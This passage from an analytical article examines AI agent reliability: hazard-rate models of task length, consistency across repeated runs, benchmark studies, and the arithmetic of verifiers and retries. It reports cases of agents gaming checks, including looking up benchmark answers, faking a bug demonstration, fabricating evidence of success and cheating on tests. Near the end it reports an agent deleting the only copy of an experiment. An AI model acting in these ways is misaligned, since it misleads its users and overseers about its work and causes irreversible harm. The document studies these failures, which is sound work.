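steps. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, makes the manageable task ten times as long. This is the best reason not to read a flattening score on short tasks as a plateau.

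The formula is a poor guide to how many steps a real coding agent can take. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a synthetic task whose steps they could control. In real programming, steps vary in difficulty, and an agent that runs the program's tests can often detect a bad step and undo it.

### Curves that agree at 50% and disagree at 99%

The half-life curve and METR's log-logistic curve can share the same 50% horizon and still differ greatly elsewhere. A third candidate is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number, $k$, to the half-life model:

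$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the half-life curve. The hazard rate falls as $t$ grows if $k$ is less than 1, and rises if $k$ is more than 1. The table shows what each curve implies for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success required | Half-life curve | Log-logistic curve, $b = 0.8$ | Weibull curve, $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 hours | 91 hours | 65 hours |
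| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 62 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second |

At 80% success, the longest estimate is about twice the shortest. At 99% it is 17 times the shortest, and at 99.9% about 80 times. Someone deciding whether to use this agent for ten-minute jobs with a 1% tolerance for failure would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the first two curves they used.

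METR fitted eleven other curves and procedures to the results for Opus 4.6, but compared them only over the range where it has data. The 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two, and the disagreement will grow towards 99%. Several of the curves predicted held-out results about equally well, so there is little basis in the data for choosing among them.

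A single fitted curve can give absurd results at 99% success. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted log-logistic curves to METR's data and got a $b$ of about 0.9 for OpenAI's o3 and about 0.6 for the much stronger Opus 4.6. Extended to 99%, those fits give o3 a horizon of about 70 seconds and Opus 4.6 one of about 20 seconds. The Opus 4.6 curve has to fit both occasional slips and very long tasks, so it is more likely that the curve is wrong for short tasks than that the model is less dependable at them.

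None of the three curves implies a plateau. Each further nine of reliability divides the manageable task length by a roughly constant factor, about 10 for the half-life curve, 18 for this log-logistic curve and 46 for this Weibull curve. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and the curve keeps its shape, tasks of a given length gain a nine about every 2, 2.4 or 3.2 years, respectively. This is Karpathy's march of nines, in which each nine takes about as long as the last. The nines would come more slowly if $b$ or $k$ fell as models improved, and they would stop if some failures persisted however short the task.

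### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, and the results seemed to favour a falling hazard rate. According to Zhao, he found a $k$ of between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Taken at face value, these values mean that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute, and that the effect is stronger for people.

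These results led Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because $k$ was below 1 for every model. Better models had a lower hazard rate throughout, but their $k$ had hardly changed over the years. For the same 50% horizon, a lower $k$ means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, so he concluded that 99% horizons were probably shorter than his half-life model had suggested. He noted that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, that the Weibull curve could make the 99% horizon a twentieth as long, and that the data couldn't settle the matter. He slightly preferred the Weibull curve because he thought it more plausible before considering the data.

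But a curve can show a falling hazard rate even if no task has one. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Every task has a constant hazard rate. Overall, the agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 56% of two-hour tasks, so it appears to lose 22% of its remaining successes in the second hour. It succeeds on 31% of seven-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks, so it appears to lose only 7% in the eighth hour. The loss shrinks without the agent becoming more careful, because the agent has almost no chance on hard tasks that long and nearly all its successes are on easy ones.

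Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote and suspected that something similar might explain the human results, which pool people of different ability. Zhao shows that it completely undermines the inference. In his model, every task has its own difficulty, and the hazard rate within a task follows a Weibull pattern with some value of $k$. A log-logistic curve with slope $b$ can then arise from any $k$ of at least $b$. Even if METR's data fit a log-logistic curve with $b = 0.8$ perfectly, the hazard rate within each task could be falling ($k = 0.8$), constant ($k = 1$) or rising ($k = 2$). Testing more tasks would not show which, because all three cases produce the same curve.

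Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases. Let $Z$ stand for the difficulty of a particular task and $s$ for a fixed unit of time. One run succeeds with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. If two runs are independent, both succeed with the square of that probability, which can be rewritten as

$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. With a constant hazard rate, two runs on one-hour tasks should both succeed exactly as often as one run succeeds on a two-hour task. If they both succeed more often than that, $k$ is above 1 and the hazard rate rises; if less often, $k$ is below 1 and the hazard rate falls.

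Zhao applied this test to two public sets of METR's runs, an older one of about 42,000 and a newer one of about 24,000. No model's 95% interval indicated a falling hazard rate in any of his main analyses. For Opus 4.6, his best estimate is that requiring a second success lowers the success rate as much as making the task 45% longer. With a constant hazard rate, it would lower the success rate as much as doubling the task's length. In the older data, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard rate, even when he compared only runs from different batches. The newer data allowed the same comparison for five leading models, and the intervals for three of them indicated a rising hazard rate.

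The evidence for a rising hazard rate is fragile. When Zhao kept only the newer tasks that people had completed while being timed, the intervals for all ten leading models included a constant hazard rate. His method also assumes that the runs of a task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that success follows a log-logistic curve. If runs that METR launched together tended to share a fault, their results would match too often, and the hazard rate would appear to rise when it didn't. Zhao found no clear sign of this, but his check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

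METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths, so reading the results as a hazard rate requires assuming that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that lasts longer. The four-hour task may instead be harder from the first minute. If difficulty for agents grows faster than human working time, Zhao's test would give the same result even if agents did not become more error-prone as they worked. He suggests cutting tasks off at several points, running each version repeatedly and planting errors to see whether agents recover. Until somebody does this with realistic programming tasks, METR's data can't show whether agents get better or worse as they work through a task.

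### Failures that recur on the same tasks

Running an agent on the same task several times helps show whether its failures are random or specific to particular tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. If a task's length fixed the chance of success and each run were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time, mostly because agents nearly always complete very short tasks and nearly always fail very long ones. The actual figure was 83%, so mixed results were less than half as common as expected under those assumptions.

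Even near a GPT-5 agent's 50% horizon, where luck should matter most, its success rate was mostly an average over tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. The agent's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always completed about a third of them, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3% of the time.

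How long a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI agents. One of METR's own programming jobs was to write simple comments in ten files of code, which took the people who maintained the code less than five minutes. Agents failed all 30 attempts. A contractor who didn't know the project took more than an hour and a half, so the job probably depended on background knowledge that neither the contractor nor the agents had. Nguyen and Fithian found more generally that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

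Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affect the horizons. Zhao describes an analysis by Jonas Moss that gave each task its own difficulty in addition to its length. An agent's chance of success on a typical four-hour task then differs from its average chance over all four-hour tasks, because the average includes some unusually hard ones. The 80% horizon changes by a factor of about ten depending on which of the two a researcher uses. Users may therefore do much better than the published figure suggests on familiar, well-tested kinds of work, and much worse on unusual tasks.

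METR's agents thus resemble the patchy agent from the first section, which always fails the same tasks, more than the erratic one, which fails at random. Requiring repeated success therefore shortens their horizons less than the half-life model implies. Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was, on average across models, about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one. With a constant hazard rate, it would be four times shorter. But patchiness makes retries less useful, because an agent that has failed a task several times will probably fail it again.

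The unanimity figure needs some caution because it covers weak models as well as strong ones. Each set of runs also repeats the same instructions, so a clearer request or a better harness might turn some of the consistent failures into successes. Some of the tasks that agents always fail may also be faulty. Still, the result fits the long-tail argument, which assumes separate failure modes, better than it fits the idea that an agent eventually fails by chance.

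This partly helps developers, because they can reproduce a failure that happens every time, trace its cause and check that a repair works, which is much harder with a fault that appears once in 50 runs. But users seldom give an agent the same job twice, so a task that it always fails looks to them like bad luck, and the length of the job gives them only a rough idea of the risk.

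## Is reliability rising as fast as average success?

Newer agents succeed on more tasks than older ones, but they aren't necessarily more reliable. To find out whether they are, testers have to run the same tasks repeatedly, vary the conditions and compare several generations of models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a team at Princeton University, is the main study of this kind.

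### The Princeton experiment

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They range from older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted tasks from two benchmarks, neither mainly about programming. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

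Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with the model's deliberate randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Twelve metrics summarise the results under four headings. Consistency is whether repeated runs produce the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness is how much of its normal success rate an agent keeps when conditions change. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, for example by refunding too much money, and how serious the violations are.

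### Outcome consistency by hand

The simplest metric is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its score for that task is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

A task's score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, four successes give a score of 0.36 and three give 0.04. Suppose an agent always solves six tasks out of ten, always fails two, and solves the other two in four runs out of five. Its outcome consistency is the average score, $(8 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.36)/10$, or about 0.87.

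In the preprint, a statistical error gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, credits four readers with spotting the error. Correcting it did not change the general trend.

Even the corrected metric measures how consistent an agent's results are, regardless of whether it succeeds. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90% scores 0.64 both before and after. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* reports a score of 0.72 for an agent with 20% accuracy and 0.70 for one with 71.5% accuracy.

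Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, their announcement of the study, that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of its failures. They deliberately designed the reliability metrics so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them. The distinction is useful because a company can more easily work around an agent that always fails on the same kinds of task than one that fails at random. But it means a slow rise in these scores isn't the same as slow progress from, say, 99% success to 99.9%.

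### How fast the two have risen

According to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a summary of the preprint by the software company causaLens, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 21 percentage points a year, while reliability rose by 0.03 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports that reliability rose a seventh as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and half as fast on the other. He attributes the sevenfold gap to the customer-service test, τ-bench, but he seems to have swapped the two benchmarks. The final paper also finds moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

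The preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version extends the period to 24 months and adds four newer models, all noticeably more accurate. Their reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file that the agents could open, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The final version blocks these routes, but some of the accuracy reported in the preprint may have come from looking up answers, so its slopes are rough estimates at best.

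### Is it an industry-wide plateau?

A caption in the paper calls reliability "an industry-wide plateau" because the three companies' models have similar scores. Similar scores suggest that the problem isn't specific to one company, but they don't show that progress has stopped, and the paper reports small gains overall.

The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers left safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. The tracker's results for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks, show which parts have changed.

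| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

About four fifths of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability. Robustness had little room to rise, because even the weakest agent kept most of its low success rate when conditions changed. In Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, an agent with 38% accuracy already has the maximum score of 1 for coping with tool failures.

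Reliability also had less room to improve. The weakest agent was 83 points short of perfect accuracy but only 0.31 short of perfect reliability. The most accurate agent closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap and half of the reliability gap. By this comparison, reliability still lags, but by much less than the sevenfold difference in slopes suggests.

The overall score will also flatten as agents approach perfection. If an erratic agent is always fully confident and only its success rate changes, going from 90% to 99% raises its overall score by about 0.066, while going from 99% to 99.9% raises it by only 0.007. Outcome consistency makes up just a ninth of the total, and every part has a maximum of 1, so repeated tenfold cuts in the failure rate would look like a plateau on this scale.

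The best evidence for a plateau is that agents' consistency has improved little. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents also remain sensitive to how a request is worded, though they cope well with real technical faults. On the GAIA benchmark, they have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they will fail.

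Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, has improved noticeably. According to the paper, this may be because laboratories trained for it. Consistency may be harder to train, or laboratories may not have tried very hard yet, and the data don't show which explanation is right. If laboratories haven't tried hard, the lag in consistency is weak evidence of how reliable agents could become.

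Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that extending their trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They reject this forecast because they expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard as the last, which is also Karpathy's assumption. They think agents need three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) to work on their own where the stakes are high, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. The experiment can't test this, because none of the agents comes close to even 99% accuracy.

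The results also don't carry over easily to programming. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so consistency depends heavily on the kind of task. The paper suggests that τ-bench may be easier to handle consistently because its tools and actions are more structured. Programming has some of that structure, since an agent can run its code and see error messages, but it also includes plenty of open-ended work.

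The researchers used one harness per benchmark. Neither was a commercial coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, though they plan to test both. The choice of harness could matter a lot, as it did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

### Repeated runs of coding tasks

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on coding agents. The benchmark has 284 tasks based on 18 open-source projects. Agents answer questions about a program, write tests for it, or refactor it (reorganise the code without changing what it does). Each agent attempts every task three times.

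A run passes only if it clears any automatic checks and another language model judges that it meets every mandatory item on an expert's checklist. In one task, agents had to explain why an email service sometimes forwarded replies to the wrong person. GPT-5.4 started the service, reproduced the fault and traced four replies, but it failed because it never tried a reply that matched no contact.

The table shows five models in their makers' own harnesses. The last column is the share of tasks on which all three runs would pass if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent.

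| Model | Average success | All three runs pass | Expected if all failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 37.4% | 24.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 22.9% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 29.2% | 7% |

Requiring success on all three runs lowers the best agents' scores by about a third. This drop is far smaller than random failures would produce, which fits the unanimous runs in METR's data. Sonnet 4.6's score falls by more than half. Its average is only about three points below Opus 4.6's, but it passes all three runs on far fewer tasks. A user who compared only averages would miss most of the difference between the two models.

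Consistent success has roughly kept pace with average success on this test. Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, the average rose by 6.1 points and the score for three successes rose by 4.9. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the gains were 7.0 and 6.3 points. In both cases, the score for three successes rose faster relative to its starting point. The comparison is weak because the test has only 284 tasks, which gives each score for three successes a margin of error of about five points. Still, it suggests that the large gap on GAIA may not apply to coding, at least when reliability is measured by repeated success rather than sameness.

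A better harness can raise average success much more than reliability. With a minimal harness that could only run text commands, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.0% and passed all three runs on 28.9% of tasks. OpenAI's own harness raised the average by more than five points, but the share of tasks passed in all three runs by only 0.3 points. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic's harness raised both by two to three points. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the model that marks the checklists, which could judge similar answers differently.

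In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran eight agent configurations five times on each of 188 tasks. The agents had to improve Python code, for instance by simplifying its logic or handling errors better, without changing what the program did. The best configuration preserved the program's behaviour in only 70% of its valid outputs. Agents haven't reached 90% reliability on tests like these, so the results can't show whether each further step, to 99% and then 99.9%, will take longer.

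### How many runs does a nine take?

High reliability is hard to demonstrate even when an agent has it. If an agent fails in a fraction $f$ of its runs, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-f)^n$, or roughly $e^{-fn}$ when $f$ is small. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is

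$$f = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Demonstrating 99% success takes about 300 runs without a failure, 99.9% takes about 3,000, and 99.99% takes about 30,000. If one run fails, demonstrating 99.9% takes about 4,700 runs.

An agent also needs about four nines of reliability to be fairly sure of passing a test for three. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure, and even one that fails once in 10,000 has only a 74% chance.

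An agent could pass all 3,000 runs of the same 30 tasks and still fail regularly on other work. If each task counts only once, a perfect record on the 26 τ-bench tasks would rule out only failure rates above about 11%. The limit would be 1.8% for GAIA and 1.1% for SWE Atlas, so none of these benchmarks has enough tasks to establish even 99% reliability.

A larger benchmark would still contain faulty tasks, which are also a problem for METR's 99% horizon. If the answer key wrongly rejects correct answers on 1% of tasks, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% will appear to fail about 2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% will appear to fail about 1.1% of the time. A tenfold improvement would therefore look like slightly less than a halving, and any further improvement could lower the measured rate only to about 1%.

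Nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks were faulty, and the faults distorted predictability scores as well as success rates. When the Princeton team compared the full set of tasks with the corrected one, most agents scored worse for predictability on the full set. Some correct answers there were graded as wrong, so agents that were confident in them looked overconfident.

Careful checking can remove many such faults, but it takes a lot of work. For SWE Atlas, three experts independently audited every task after an earlier quality review. Auditing 3,000 different tasks this way would take more than ten times as much work, and the agents would then have to do all the tasks, some of which might each take a skilled person a day. Companies could instead count failures in real use, where there are far more jobs, but they would miss the ones nobody noticed.

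## Can the remaining failures be caught before they do harm?

People can safely rely on an agent that gets one job in ten wrong if a test, a second model or a person stops the bad work before anyone uses it. This is difficult because an agent that fails is more likely to hand over something that looks finished than to crash or report that it is stuck.

### What the failures look like

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,843 runs of seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. They annotated 1,794 of the runs, including 1,184 failures. Two people reviewed every failed run, starting from a language model's draft annotations, and marked the error that decided the outcome, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

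The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The deciding error typically came at step 7, the run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first sign of trouble appeared around step 16. In one run, a GPT-5 agent tried to move into a project's folder, and the command failed without printing anything. The agent treated the lack of output as success and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project's history.

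In 58% of the failures, the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that would have prevented the error. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 33%, and obstacles in the environment accounted for most of the rest. The most common error, at 31% of all failures, was acting on an unchecked assumption. Failing to check may be one of the shared habits that training can correct, but "unchecked assumption" is a broad label that the annotators applied in hindsight, and an agent can't check everything.

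Even among successful runs, 71% contained at least one mistake. But the agent reacted to a warning sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. In 26% of failed runs, it made up evidence of success, usually when the run could no longer succeed. The models date from 2025 and none passed more than 45% of the tasks, so current agents may fail in different proportions.

A manager who only checks whether a tool finishes its jobs will miss many failures. In *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), four models attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each. GPT-5 submitted a patch (a set of changes to the code) in every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure, because nothing crashes and the code is well formed but does the wrong thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in only 70%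 of its runs, yet it solved more tasks than GPT-5.

Mehta found that an agent's wrong patches for the same task were much more alike than patches for different tasks, and concluded that the agent keeps misreading the bug in the same way. That comparison is weak evidence, since any two patches for the same bug have a lot in common. But on almost every task either all five runs succeeded or none did, much like the unanimous runs in METR's data. Asking the agent to first explain the bug or write a failing test barely changed the success rate. When Mehta fixed the bug beforehand, the models still edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

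*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and science. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Software agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages led them to correct the mistakes. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. This contrast is based on small samples, but it suggests that good feedback from the environment can make up for an agent's failure to notice its own errors.

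### Failures aimed at the check

Some faulty work gets through because the agent passes the check without doing the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, traces it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. If passing a test earns the reward, training also reinforces any trick that passes the test.

*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* gives an everyday example. Its author asked OpenAI's Codex which change had introduced a bug, then asked for a video as proof. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. The author then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure.

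In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 again did well compared with its rivals on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, but cheated 11% of the time.

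These tests measure how often models cheat when they have an opportunity, not how often they cheat in ordinary work. But according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the rate per opportunity should be very close to zero because agents have many such opportunities a day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 opportunities a day would cheat at least once on 55% of days. Still, the huge differences between models of the same period suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

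### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose that an agent is right with probability $p$, and that a verifier passes all right work and a fraction $f$ of wrong work. The wrong share of the accepted work is then

$$w = \frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the agent gets 900 jobs out of 1,000 right and 100 wrong. If 10% of the wrong ones get through ($f = 0.1$), 10 of the 910 accepted jobs are wrong, or 1.1%. If half get through ($f = 0.5$), 50 of the 950 accepted jobs are wrong, or 5.3%.

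When failures are rare, $w$ is close to $(1-p)f$, so the agent's nines and the verifier's nines roughly add up. For example, if an agent is right 90% of the time and a verifier stops 99% of its wrong work, the accepted work reaches almost three nines (99.9%). Even if agents stopped improving, better checks could make their accepted work more dependable.

Ordinary tests stop far less than 99% of wrong work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. About one in five failed. In one task, 25 patches handled database passwords correctly only if the password was text, and the original test had tried only text passwords. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the stronger tests are right, that agent got 37.8% of the tasks wrong and the original tests missed 16.6 percentage points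 of those failures, so $f$ is about 0.44.

Cheating raises $f$ because it targets the verifier. If a fifth of the wrong work comes from cheating and always passes, and the verifier passes 10% of the rest, $f$ is 0.28. For the agent that is right 90% of the time, the share of accepted work that is wrong then rises from 1.1% to 3%.

### When retries help

If the verifier rejects an attempt, the harness can tell the agent to try again. This works well for the erratic agent, which fails any task one time in ten, but not for the patchy agent, which always fails the same tenth of its tasks. In the table, the verifier accepts all correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and each agent retries until the verifier accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

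| Attempts allowed | Erratic agent: jobs unfinished | Erratic agent: accepted work that is wrong | Patchy agent: jobs unfinished | Patchy agent: accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.1% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| No limit | 0 | 1.1% | 0 | 10% |

The erratic agent finishes nearly everything within three attempts, and its accepted work is no worse than before. Retries don't help the patchy agent, because each one is another wrong attempt that the verifier has a 10% chance of accepting. With unlimited attempts, the verifier eventually accepts all the agent's wrong work. The calculation assumes that each attempt is wrong in a new way. If the agent keeps submitting the same patch, the same tests will keep rejecting it, so the retries waste money but do no harm.

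Real agents have some of both problems. In Mehta's experiment, eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run, so retrying or switching models would not have helped with those. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models revised their patches using feedback from model-written tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed those tests rose from 229 to 251. But the number that also passed a hidden set of tests rose only from 179 to 187, so the revisions added more wrong patches than right ones.

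Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already argued that retries can't make a verifier less likely to pass wrong work, so they can improve results only up to a limit, however much computing power is available. On short programming problems, weaker models' answers that passed the tests were more often wrong, so some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by a stronger model, even with unlimited retries. When the researchers penalized each wrong answer that got through, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. The models they tested are now old, but the argument applies to any imperfect verifier.

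A sensible harness would therefore stop after two or three rejections and pass the job to a stronger model or a person. In the example, this would keep nearly all the benefit of retrying for the erratic agent and prevent most of the harm to the patchy agent's users.

### Better tests

Testing more inputs can lower $f$. *Agentic test processes* describes its author's former employer, the chip company Centaur, which had about 1,000 machines constantly generating and running random tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. The company spent about 55% of its effort on testing and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, even though designers didn't review one another's code by default. This shows what heavy testing can do, though with designs written by people, not agents. The author finds the tests that models write by default poor. When he has a model write a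 program that generates random tests, the program usually finds real bugs within minutes, but he still has to tell the model what to vary.

Tests can also be too strict. According to Wu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the official solution. Yu's team revised or removed those tests before the main experiment. Wu and colleagues also describe a study that used model-written tests to filter patches. The filter rejected four fifths of the good patches, and fewer than half of the patches it kept were good.

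### Second models as reviewers

Leading models cannot yet reliably judge one another's work. Rahman and colleagues had six of these models judge 600 software runs, about half of which were failures. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but its precision implies that it also rejected 55% of the good runs. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 17% of the good runs but missed 68% of the failures.

If a verifier passes only a fraction $g$ of right work, the wrong share becomes

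$$w = \frac{(1-p)f}{pg+(1-p)f}$$

If an agent is right 90% of the time, these error rates imply that 4.2% of the work GPT-5.5 accepted as judge would be wrong, and 8.4% of the work Opus 4.6 accepted, compared with 10% with no check. GPT-5.5 would also reject more than half of the agent's work.

Finding where a run went wrong is harder still. The best judge identified the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. But Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on runs with labelled mistakes, and it did better than the large models. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts at each task raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 75.6% to 78.0%. Developers can therefore train models to judge runs better, though the gain on software tasks was small.

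Stopping a run before it goes wrong would be better than rejecting it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read runs up to a certain step and judge whether they were already unrecoverable. Even with the task's requirements, the model identified only 29% of the unrecoverable runs, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures in time. With only the task's name, its detection rate fell to 18%.

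### Formal proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test tries only some of them. In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification of what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the post as quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the runtime, the supporting software that programs written in the Lean language need in order to run.

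Proofs used to take too much work for most software, but agents are changing that. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real programs with almost no human labour, and that they also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

The weak point is the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cautions that a proof checker's acceptance doesn't show that the specification captures what the user wanted. A bad program can meet a specification that requires almost nothing. Models can also copy a program's faults into its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when a model's specification approved a faulty program, copied faults were a more common reason than weak requirements. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that matched the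 original requirement.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) extends formal proof to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and identifies writing the specification as the main unsolved problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) finds that agents write correct specifications less often for harder problems, and that an agent that succeeds once often fails on another attempt. Proof can make $f$ practically zero for errors that the specification rules out, but it doesn't prevent other errors.

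### Limiting the damage

An agent can also do harm while producing a correct result, and no check of the finished code will catch that harm. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

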